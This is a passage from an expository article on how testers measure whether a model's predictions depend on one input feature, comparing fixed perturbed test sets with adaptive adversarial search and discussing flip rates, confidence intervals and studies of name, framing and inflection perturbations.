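# Testing whether a model depends on a feature: fixed perturbed test sets and adaptive search

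## What it means for a model to depend on a feature

A machine-learning model depends on a feature of its input if changing only that feature can change the model's prediction. The feature might be a person's name in a job application, a variable name in a piece of code, or the angle of a photograph. Ordinary test scores rarely reveal this dependence because the feature varies along with everything else in the test data. Testers therefore change the feature on purpose, using either a fixed perturbed set or adaptive search. A fixed perturbed set is a set of changed inputs that testers prepare once and run every model on. In adaptive search, a program tries changes on one particular model, guided by that model's responses, until the prediction changes or the program reaches its limit on runs.

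A language model that screens CVs receives a job posting and a candidate's profile and returns "yes" (call the candidate) or "no". In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a fixed test set to find out whether the candidate's name affects the answers of fourteen such models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they built four pairs of profiles with the same education, employment history, age and gender. One profile in each pair had a name from a list of distinctively Black American names, and the other had a name from a list of distinctively White ones. Every model judged the same 24,024 pairs. The design copies field experiments in labour economics, in which researchers send employers matched fictitious CVs. Bertrand and Mullainathan published the best-known of these experiments in 2004.

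An adaptive search on the same screener starts from a single CV, such as one the model rejected. The program changes the name at the top, runs the model again, and checks the response. If the model exposes its probability of saying "yes", the program can identify which names raise that probability and try more names like them. It stops at the first "yes". The result is either a name that changes this model's decision on this CV, or the finding that a given number of attempts found no such name.

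Both procedures use the same terms. A *feature* is any property of the input that a tester can vary. A *perturbation* is a change to an input x that alters the feature under test and, ideally, nothing else. The *allowed changes*, written S(x), are all the perturbed versions of x that the tester accepts as fair. For a CV, these might be the same document under each of 300 other names. A perturbation is *label-preserving* if it doesn't change the correct answer. A *flip* occurs when a perturbation changes the model's prediction.

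The result of a test depends on which variants S(x) includes, and calling the feature "the name" doesn't specify which names to use. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise CVs under names from eight race-and-gender groups, then looked for large shifts in how the summaries described the candidate. In seven of the eight combinations of model and measure, two names from the same racial group produced such shifts less often than two names from different racial groups. A tester who made no mistake but included only names from one racial group in S(x) would have found less dependence on the name.

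### The average and the worst-case flip rate

Given a model f and the allowed changes, there are two natural quantities to ask for. The average flip rate is

$$A = \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathbb{E}_{s \in S(x)} \, \mathbf{1}[f(s) \neq f(x)]$$

where the last term is 1 if s flips the prediction and 0 if it does not. In words: draw an input at random, draw one of its allowed changes at random, and A is the chance of a flip. The worst-case flip rate is

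$$W = \mathbb{E}_x \, \max_{s \in S(x)} \, \mathbf{1}[f(s) \neq f(x)]$$

which is the share of inputs that at least one allowed change flips. A prepared list of names leads most directly to A and a search to W, although what each method really estimates needs more care than that.

A and W can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two screeners judge the same 100 CVs under the same 50 substitute names. The first changes its decision on only four CVs, but does so for every substitute name, so its A and W are both 4%. The second changes its decision on all 100 CVs, but for only one of the 50 names on each. Its A is 2%, half the first screener's, while its W is 100%, 25 times the first screener's.

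An average cannot exceed a maximum, so A is never larger than W. Adding names to S(x) can raise W but cannot lower it, while A can move either way. A worst-case rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports what S(x) contained, and an average rate means little without the probability of drawing each name.

Real figures give a sense of the distance between the two. In one part of their study Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score CVs from 1 to 10 for fit, in 5,000 groups of eight that differed only in the name. With a pass mark of 6, two names drawn from the same group fell on opposite sides of the mark 5.6% of the time. That is A, if each of the eight names takes its turn as the original. They do not give W, but arithmetic bounds it. If k of the eight names pass, k(8 − k) of the 28 possible pairs disagree, so a group with any disagreement at all has at least 7 disagreeing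 pairs and at most 16. An average of 5.6% then requires that somewhere between 10% and 22% of the groups contain a name that changes the outcome. So W is roughly two to four times A here, and that is with only eight names to choose from. (Some of these flips would also turn up on a rerun under the same name, which is a matter for controls.)

The right quantity to measure depends on the tester's purpose. If an employer wants to know how many of next year's decisions the name will sway, it is A, provided the names in the test appear about as often as they do among real applicants. If a rejected applicant asks whether a different name could have got them through, or if someone can choose a name in order to get through, it is W. It seems a mistake to call either one "the" dependence of the model on the name.

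Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, make a related point about single predictions. In their example, an insurer whose model turns a client down wants to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision. They define robustness as the probability that a plausible perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, and compare this with a common worst-case measure, the distance to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. The two measures can disagree because a case close to the model's decision boundary in a single narrow direction may have fewer plausible perturbations that cross it than a case further away with the boundary curving around it on several sides. On two small standard datasets, the two measures gave partly different rankings of the test cases.

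Some measures fall between the average case and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) sets a tolerance ρ and counts an input as a failure only if more than that share of its perturbations produce a wrong answer. With finitely many perturbations and a tolerance of zero, one wrong answer is enough, as in the worst case; a higher tolerance ignores rarer errors. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) uses one procedure to test both cases. The procedure draws candidate perturbations along one "dimension" (the paper's word for a feature) and scores the model on each, then keeps the mean score for an average-case test and the lowest for a worst-case test. The paper recommends setting the worst-case pass mark as a difference from the average case, so the tester has to measure both.

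Two other numbers are easy to confuse with flip rates. One is the gap between groups, which most hiring audits report. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap, so a model can flip often and still have a small gap. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini said "yes" to White-coded and Black-coded names at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.14 percentage points that they could not distinguish from zero. Yet it gave different answers to the two members of a pair 1,775 times, or in 7.4% of all pairs, with 871 flips favouring the White-coded name and 904 favouring the Black-coded one. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, had a clear gap of 2.12 points in favour of White-coded names but gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs.

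Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, had described this possibility with a made-up loan program. If the program favours one race on some applications and the other race on as many others, the approval rates are equal even though the applicant's race still decides individual cases. They therefore defined a "causal discrimination score", the share of inputs for which some change to the chosen characteristic changes the output, which is W. They also proved that the largest gap between groups never exceeds this score, so a large gap proves dependence, but a gap of zero does not rule it out.

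The other number is *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model gets right originally and under every allowed change. Unlike W, it depends on which answers are correct. An input that gets the same wrong answer under every name adds nothing to W or to robust accuracy. If the accuracy on the original inputs is Acc and all perturbations are label-preserving, robust accuracy is at least Acc − W and at most the smaller of Acc and 1 − W. For a model with 90% accuracy and a W of 20%, robust accuracy is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many of the flips fall on inputs the model originally got right. CV screening usually has no agreed correct answer, and without one a tester can count flips but can't measure robust accuracy.

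### Why a perturbed set is out-of-domain

An *out-of-domain* test set is one whose inputs differ systematically from the training data. Otherwise identical CVs with randomly assigned names fit this definition, even though the model has probably seen each name many times. In text that people write, names go together with neighbourhoods, schools and occupations, and assigning names at random breaks those associations.

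The shift also makes the test informative. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the training examples often produced contradictions by negating the first sentence, so words like "no" and "never" predicted the label "contradiction". On test data written the same way, a model that relies on those words scores as well as one that has understood the sentences. The tester can distinguish the two models only on inputs where those words appear without a contradiction, or a contradiction appears without those words.

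Data from another source are also out-of-domain, but they are much less useful for testing whether a model depends on a feature. Li and colleagues cite reading-comprehension models that were trained on Wikipedia and did badly on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The drop is worth knowing about, but vocabulary, style and subject all changed together, so it doesn't show which of them the model depended on. Tan and colleagues similarly criticize crowdsourced challenge sets, which shift several dimensions at once unless their makers take care to prevent this. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) advises evaluators at the US Department of Defense to test separately for small perturbations of individual samples and for shifts in the whole distribution of the data. A fixed perturbed set fits both categories,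 because the tester alters individual samples and thereby produces a set whose distribution has shifted, ideally in one feature.

### Features that should not matter and features that should

A flipped prediction counts against the model only when the feature ought to be irrelevant. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the CheckList testing toolkit, separates two kinds of test. In an invariance test, the tester applies label-preserving perturbations and expects the prediction to stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that ought to matter and expects the prediction to move in a particular direction, or at least not in the wrong one. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make a sentiment model rate the tweet as more positive.

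One feature can call for both tests. Ribeiro and colleagues used pairs of questions from Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing a person's name with the same new name in both questions should not change the answer. Two language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, failed this test on 11.8% and 9.4% of cases. Replacing the name in only one question gives the two questions different meanings, and the models failed to give the expected answer on 35.1% and 30.1% of these cases. A model that ignored names would have passed the first test perfectly and done very badly on the second. These models are long out of date, but both kinds of test are still used. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies them to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

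Whether a feature should matter thus depends on the task, and the tester must decide this before counting anything. Galhotra and colleagues note that a program for recognising cats should respond differently to cats and dogs, and that whoever commissions the test should leave such characteristics off the list. A and W measure failure only in the invariance case; in an expected-change test, the tester counts the predictions that did not change as they should have. Invariance is the main subject from here on.

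### Where the two methods come from

Fixed perturbed sets belong to the tradition of challenge sets, which are collections of test items that people design around a suspected weakness. CheckList is a later, partly automated example that generates items in bulk from templates and word lists. Adaptive search comes from work on adversarial examples, which are small changes sought to make a model err. Scher and Trügler trace this work back to papers by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and by Lowd and Meek in 2005, with Szegedy and colleagues first describing the effect for neural networks about a decade later. *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation* (Hara, Ikeno and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic problem as finding the smallest change r for which the model puts x + r in a different class from x.

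That formula does not refer to a particular feature. Many attacks on text models alter several properties of the input at once, and according to Tan and colleagues, the early ones often altered the meaning as well, so that the "wrong" answer was no longer wrong. They proposed confining the search to one dimension, which turns an attack into a test of dependence. They also gave the main reason for searching, which is that people cannot work out which inputs a large model will fail on, so the examples they write by hand are unlikely to be the ones it handles worst. Fairness testing developed similarly on a smaller scale. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Themis, the tool of Galhotra and colleagues, generates its test inputs at random, while a later tool, Aequitas, starts with random inputs and then searches near those that revealed discrimination.

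## Building and scoring a fixed perturbed test set

### From seed inputs to a frozen set

The tester makes most of the decisions that shape the result of a fixed test before running any model. The first is which *seed inputs*, or originals, to perturb. Real inputs from the intended use are the natural choice, and an invariance test doesn't need correct answers for them, because it only compares two predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues used unlabelled tweets about airlines. They also wrote inputs from scratch, using templates such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." with a list of words for each slot. Templates give full control over the sentence and produce many cases with little effort, but the results look less like what users write. Keeping only the seeds that a model answers correctly makes the set depend on that model and leaves flips from wrong to right out of the count.

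The tester next lists the values that the feature may take. For a name, this is a list of names. Other features are harder. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, describe a procedure for the tables of numbers and categories that banks use. They limit each numerical change to a small fraction of the variable's standard deviation and keep the correlations between variables, so that a record with higher inflation tends to get lower unemployment. Categories have no natural small step, and changing a record's season but not its temperature can produce a day that never occurs, so they allow only combinations that appear in the training data.

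The next step is to write the rule, template or editing prompt that makes the change. Everything else should stay identical, down to the character. In the examples in *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for editing text without changing its meaning, only the question in a multiple-choice item changes, and the answer options stay the same byte for byte. Even simple rules can have side effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, added noise, blur, fog and other defects to photographs to make a test set called ImageNet-C. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage. When a rule changes the name on a CV, the usual mistake is to leave the old name in the email address. Editing prompts need the closest checking, because a language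 model that rewrites a passage to change one thing may also change others.

The tester also decides how many variants, k, to draw for each input and how to draw them. One variant per input, drawn at random from S(x), is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average flip rate A. A worst-case score counts an input as a failure if any of its variants flips the model's output, so the tester needs many variants of each input. If some names are more common among real applicants, the tester can draw them more often, or draw uniformly and weight the results later.

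After that the set should not change, and any later correction should get a new version number. Storing the perturbed inputs is safer than storing the code that made them, because many rules involve chance (every fog cloud in ImageNet-C is different). Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because this biases the set towards that model's peculiarities. They accept trying a model on a handful of early edits to see which kinds are worth the effort. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in the test and ask researchers to state whether they did.

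Finally, the tester runs every model on the originals and the variants with the same prompt and settings. Testers often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, close to zero so that answers vary less between runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the tester wants to study low temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores noisier. For example, if a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions in a true/false test, then at temperature zero every question scores either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller prefers to use the model's probability for each answer where it is available, and otherwise to average several answers per question.

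### Designs, and what each one isolates

The simplest design is the paired swap, in which each input gets one counterpart that differs in the value of one feature, as in the hiring experiment of Gao and colleagues. If the swap changes nothing else, a flip in the model's output is due to that feature or to chance.

In a graded design, a rule applies the same change at increasing strength. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels each, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. For each kind, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The score for one kind, such as fog, isolates a feature that the mean over all 15 kinds mixes with others. The levels also show where a model starts to fail. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*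 (2026) records the lowest level at which accuracy drops below a fixed fraction of the model's own unperturbed accuracy. This level is undefined for a model whose accuracy never drops that far. Someone needs to check the top levels by eye. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object, leaving no clearly right answer.

Each of CheckList's invariance tests applies one label-preserving rule to many inputs, so how well the test isolates a feature depends on the rule. On the airline tweets, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. This excludes some flips by models that were close to undecided, so their failure rates can be lower than plain flip rates. In their late 2019 test of switching people's names, Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 15.1% of the tweets,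 Amazon's on 9.1% and Microsoft's on 2.4%. A full CheckList suite covers many features, so an average over the suite can't show how much a model depends on names.

To build a contrast set, experts edit test items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. When it does, a model that ignores the edit gets the item wrong. In one of the sets of Gardner and colleagues, the original sentence is about an astronaut who followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA. The edit replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order of the two events. Many edits change more than one word. To turn a negative film review into a positive one, the editor changed the premise from "promising" to "perfect" and the gags from "copious" to "hilarious", along with several other phrases. If a model gets the edited review wrong, we can't tell which phrase caused the error. Gardner and colleagues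 recommend labelling each edit by type to recover some of this information. On the dataset about the order of events, a model got 66.5% of the items right when the edit changed the order in which the events appeared, and 60.0% when it changed a word like "before".

A challenge set doesn't have to contain originals. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models for natural language inference take a second sentence to follow from the first whenever all its words appear there. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". They tested for this and two narrower shortcuts with a set called HANS. For each shortcut, HANS has five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template. Without originals,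 the tester can't count flips, so they compare accuracy on the two halves. Four models of the time, including BERT, were almost always right where a shortcut works, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it fails.

Each part of HANS targets one shortcut but mixes several grammatical constructions. Where word overlap pointed to the wrong answer, BERT was right 39% of the time when the sentence joined two people with "and", but never when the subject and object changed places. A low score on this part therefore reflects the difficulty of the grammar as well as reliance on overlap. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, found that the best score of any accurate model was 98.9% on the overlap part, but only 71.2% and 70.3% on the parts for the two narrower shortcuts.

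### Scores and what they leave out

The most common score is the drop in accuracy from the originals to the variants. If $n_{rw}$ answers go from right to wrong and $n_{wr}$ from wrong to right, out of n, the identity given in *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{perturbed}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{original}} = \frac{n_{wr} - n_{rw}}{n}$$

so flips in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the gap between groups. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) has a good example from models that locate buttons and other elements on a computer screen. Changing the visual style of the screen turned 378 of 4,680 predictions from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 58/4,680, or 1.2 percentage points, which the statistical test could not distinguish from zero. But 698 predictions had changed, a flip rate of 14.9%. Another type of perturbation in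 the same study flipped 726 predictions, hardly more, and did significantly reduce accuracy, because more of its flips went the wrong way.

The same thing happens with text. In *perturber*, one type of word edit changed about fifty of each model's answers but left every model's accuracy almost unchanged. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which added irrelevant context to questions, gives some evidence that such changes are not just random. For each of eight recent models, it split the data at random into two halves and correlated the question-by-question changes between them. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, so many questions changed in the same direction in both halves.

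On yes/no questions, every flip makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so the flip rate is $(n_{rw} + n_{wr})/n$. With more possible answers, a model can also change from one wrong answer to another, and the tester has to decide whether this counts as a flip. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of paraphrased questions, scored mathematics problems both ways.

The flip rate doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. In a study of how the order of multiple-choice options affects answers, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that more accurate models flip much less (a rank correlation of −0.95), but notes that a low flip rate doesn't imply high accuracy. It therefore makes sense to report the original accuracy alongside the flip rate.

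Consistency is a stricter score. It is the share of groups, each an original and all its variants, in which the model gets every answer right. If all the variants preserve the label, this is robust accuracy over the prepared list. Gardner and colleagues use the same score for contrast sets, where the right answers differ within a group. Consistency falls as groups get larger, even if the model is equally accurate on every item. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each item, independently of the others, has a consistency of 81% on groups of two and 59% on groups of five.

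A tester can learn more from a model's consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both versions right, by comparing it with the share that independent errors would produce. One of the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues has 150 pairs of sentences in which a changed noun phrase should make a grammatical parser attach the phrase to a different word. The parser they tested was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. It mostly kept the same attachment whatever the phrase contained, so being right on one sentence usually meant being wrong on the other. On film reviews, a BERT model scored 93.8% and 84.2%, and its consistency of 77.8% is very close to the 79% that unrelated errors would give.

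The worst of k, which is W measured on the k prepared variants, also depends on k. Suppose each variant has an independent 5% chance of flipping the prediction for reasons unrelated to the feature. At least one variant will then flip the prediction for 5% of inputs when k is 1, about 40% when k is 10, and about 92% when k is 50. A worst-of-k figure is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how often predictions flip for unrelated reasons.

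### Confidence intervals when inputs have several variants

The results from fifty versions of one CV with different names are correlated, because they all depend on how qualified the candidate is. Many of the names may change the decision for a candidate close to the cut-off, but perhaps none will for one who is clearly qualified. Treating each comparison as independent usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

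The screener described earlier changed its decision on four of 100 CVs, each time under all 50 substitute names. Those 200 flips in 5,000 comparisons are a rate of 4%. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 0.28 percentage points. But all 50 comparisons for a given CV had the same result, so the effective sample size is 100 and the standard error is 2.0 points, seven times as large.

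The remedy is to work by input. With the same number of variants for each of n inputs, let $r_i$ be the share of variants that flip input i. Then

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (r_i - \hat{A})^2}$$

For other scores, or when inputs have different numbers of variants, the tester can use a bootstrap. A program draws n inputs at random with replacement, each with all its variants, and recomputes the score. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the screener above, the interval is about 1% to 8%.

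Miller reaches the same correction with a formula for "clustered" standard errors, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. One of his examples, the MGSM benchmark, closely resembles a perturbed set because it has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 items carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. To compare two models on the same set, he recommends first taking the difference between their scores on each question, which removes the variation from some questions being harder for both. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and clustered comparisons.

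Uncertainty estimates sometimes need to account for the choice of templates or names as well as the choice of inputs. HANS has 1,000 sentences from each template, and a thousand more would reveal little about constructions that the templates don't cover. Similarly, name tests use the same few names on every CV. A confidence interval computed by resampling only the CVs applies to those names, and a claim about names in general requires resampling the names too.

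### A benchmark of names, credentials and framing

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, used paired swaps to test language models on ten kinds of decision, including criminal sentencing, hiring, medical treatment, lending and investment. They wrote 3,000 vignettes (short case descriptions), partly with a language model, with 100 for each combination of kind of decision and type of swap. Each vignette has a base version and a swapped version, and ends with a fixed set of options, such as "buy", "hold" or "sell".

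A demographic swap changes a name or another marker of identity, such as "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". An authority swap changes a credential or the source of a claim, such as "a Harvard study" to "a community college study". A framing swap states the same fact differently, such as changing "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died".

In February 2026 Basu and Chakraborty ran eleven models at a temperature of at most 0.1. The main results come from only ten vignettes per domain and type of swap for each model, or about 300 pairs per model. These are the flip rates in per cent:

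| Model | Overall | Authority | Framing | Demographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
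| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Authority swaps flipped 5.8% of decisions on average across domains, framing swaps 5.0% and demographic swaps 2.2%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the field focuses too much on demographic bias. However, much of the difference comes from finance, where authority swaps flipped 22.6% of decisions and framing swaps 20.4%. Without finance, the averages for authority and framing fall to 3.9% and 3.3%.

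These numbers look small next to the study's own measure of noise. On 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, about 5% of decisions flipped. The swaps produced 140 flips, or 4.3% of pairs, which is a lower rate. Demographic swaps stayed below 5% in every domain, so despite its title, the paper gives no good evidence that changing a name affected decisions more than changing punctuation or a synonym. The results for finance are well above the noise. The baseline is somewhat puzzling, since three of the models flipped on just over 1% of the real swaps, and a separate baseline for each model would have helped. Basu and Chakraborty also describe a test that compares each swap with 20 random word substitutions, but they report no results from it.

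The samples are also small. Each model's rate for one type of swap comes from about 100 pairs. A rate of 2% therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 10% on authority swaps has an interval of 5.5% to 17%. Most of the ranking in the table could change with another sample of vignettes. The intervals for each domain pool about 110 answers from the eleven models and treat them as independent. If every model judged the same ten vignettes, a single vignette that changed all eleven models' answers would add ten percentage points to its domain's rate.

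Some swaps may change relevant information. In the finance example, the source of a "strong buy" rating changes from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst to a retail investor's blog, and a careful investor might reasonably treat the two differently.

The vignettes are synthetic and in English. As a check, Basu and Chakraborty built 300 more from real criminal records in the COMPAS dataset. GPT-5.2 flipped on 7.5% of the demographic swaps, 14% of the authority swaps and 16% of the framing swaps, all well above its rates in the table. Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign that the synthetic set understates the problem, though they tested only one model this way, with 50 pairs each for authority and framing.

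They also used the benchmark to test a remedy in which the model only extracts facts into fixed fields and an ordinary program makes the decision. Flip rates fell for seven of nine models, including from 5.5% to zero for Kimi-K2.5, but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they then revised the extraction prompt in response to the remaining flips, which reduced them from five to four, too small a change to count as an improvement.

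## Searching for a change that flips the prediction

### The search loop and its parts

Adaptive searches differ in how they choose the next change to try, but most follow the same loop:

1. Run the model on the original input and record its prediction, along with the probability of that prediction if the model exposes it.
2. Propose changes to the current version of the input and discard those that break the rules.
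3. Run the model on each remaining candidate and score it. A common score is 1 minus the probability of the original prediction, so a higher score means that the candidate is closer to a flip.
4. If a candidate changes the prediction, save it and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the best-scoring candidate, or the best few, and go back to step 2.
6. Give up when the query budget is spent or no allowed changes remain.

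*TextAttack* (2020) describes a software framework for such searches on text and splits them into four parts that a tester can vary independently. A *transformation* proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym. *Constraints* rule out some of these changes, for instance if the new word is a different part of speech. A *goal function* defines success, which may be any change of label or a change to one particular label. The *search method* determines which candidates to run next. The transformation and constraints define the allowed changes S(x), and the goal function defines a flip. For a given model and set of inputs, these three parts determine the worst-case flip rate W, while the search method affects only how much of W the tester finds.

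Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that papers introducing a new search method often changed the constraints as well. For example, TextFooler, a widely used word-swapping attack, outperformed an earlier genetic algorithm in a comparison where the two used different filters on the altered text. A higher success rate could then come from a better search or from looser rules. For the same reason, the TextAttack framework's documentation page *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* advises against comparing ready-made attacks directly.

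### MORPHEUS, a search over word forms

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, restricted the transformation to one feature, inflection, meaning the endings and other changes of form that mark tense, number and so on. Many second-language speakers, and speakers of dialects such as Singapore English, use forms that differ from Standard English ("He want to see how we talk"). Their program, MORPHEUS, looks for the combination of word forms that a model handles worst. Its objective is

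$$x' = \underset{x_c}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(y, f(x_c))$$

where y is the correct answer, each candidate $x_c$ is the input with some nouns, verbs or adjectives in another form, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. A word must keep its part of speech, so "duck" as a noun can become "ducks" but not "ducking".

MORPHEUS goes through the sentence one word at a time instead of trying every combination of changes. At each noun, verb or adjective, it runs the model on the sentence with each alternative form of the word, usually fewer than five. It keeps the form that raises the loss most, or leaves the word alone if none raises it, and carries the resulting sentence on to the next word. It stops as soon as the model's score on the task falls to zero. If the score is still above zero at the end of the sentence, it makes a second pass from the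 last word to the first, because early choices in the first pass may have led it away from a combination that works.

In one published example, a model used an accompanying passage to correctly answer "2018" to the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" If the search succeeded on its first pass, it went as follows. The program tried "are", "was" and the other forms of "is", and kept "are". It left "suspended" and "team" unchanged because no other form of either word raised the loss. It then changed "scheduled" to "schedule" and "return" to "returned". The model's output for the resulting question, "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", was "no answer", and the search stopped.

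By a rough count, "is" has seven other forms, "suspended", "scheduled" and "return" have three each, and "team" has one. The whole pass therefore takes 17 runs of the model, while trying every combination would take 1,023. The program never tested most combinations, and "returned" alone might have been enough to flip the prediction.

Tan and colleagues warn against guiding the search with exact match or F1 (the overlap in words between the given and the correct answer), the usual scores for question answering. These tend to stay at their maximum for most candidates and then drop suddenly, so the program can't use them to tell which candidates are closer to changing the prediction. The loss is a better guide because it changes gradually. For translation models, they worked without access to the model's probabilities and used the translation score, which also changes gradually.

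They compared the search with a baseline that gave each eligible word a random form. The question-answering rows below show average F1 on answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. The last row shows BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Model | Original | Random forms | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with GloVe word vectors | 78.7 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
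| BERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 82.9 |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Transformer-big, English to French | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

With random forms, SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 lost 0.3 points, and a tester would probably have concluded that it ignores inflection. The search lowered its score by 9 points. For the translation model, random forms already caused more than half of the drop that the search produced, so the search added less. The question-answering models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions without an answer, did worse partly because altered word forms pushed them towards "no answer".

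These figures depend on both S(x) and the search method. When Tan and colleagues let words change their part of speech, scores fell by about another 10% of the original score, though they suspect that many of those changes altered the meaning. They also tried choosing each word's form independently of the other changes, which lets the program test all the words at once. With this weaker search, SpanBERT scored 74.4 instead of 69.5, which made it look about five points more robust.

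The models in the table are long out of date, but searches still flip the predictions of current ones. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, attacked Jev, a model that takes instructions and an observation and returns a choice, a judgment or a score. They used a mixture of attacks on text, including TextFooler, along with bounded changes to sensor readings. Of the cases that Jev originally got right, 69.7% had at least one altered version that it got wrong. The figure falls to 36.6% if we count only altered versions from which two other language models could still recover the correct answer. Without that check, results varied widely by task. The attacks succeeded on 93.9% of film-review sentences when Jev chose a sentiment label from a list, but on 3.3% of requests where it chose a software function. These attacks change spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure, so unlike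 MORPHEUS, they don't show which feature Jev depends on.

### Other search methods

When S(x) is small, the tester can run the model on every input in it. Testing 300 substitute names on a CV takes 300 runs and shows whether any of them flips the decision. This *exhaustive* search is the only method here that always finds a flip if one exists, but it soon becomes impractical when changes can be combined. Yoo and colleagues note that a text of $\ell$ words with $t$ substitutes for each has $(t+1)^\ell - 1$ altered versions. For 20 words with four substitutes each, that is about 95 trillion.

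*Random* search draws changes from S(x) without using earlier responses. If a share p of the allowed changes flips the prediction, the chance that B draws find at least one is $1-(1-p)^B$. About 300 draws give a 95% chance of a flip when p is 1%, but random search will probably miss much rarer flips. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

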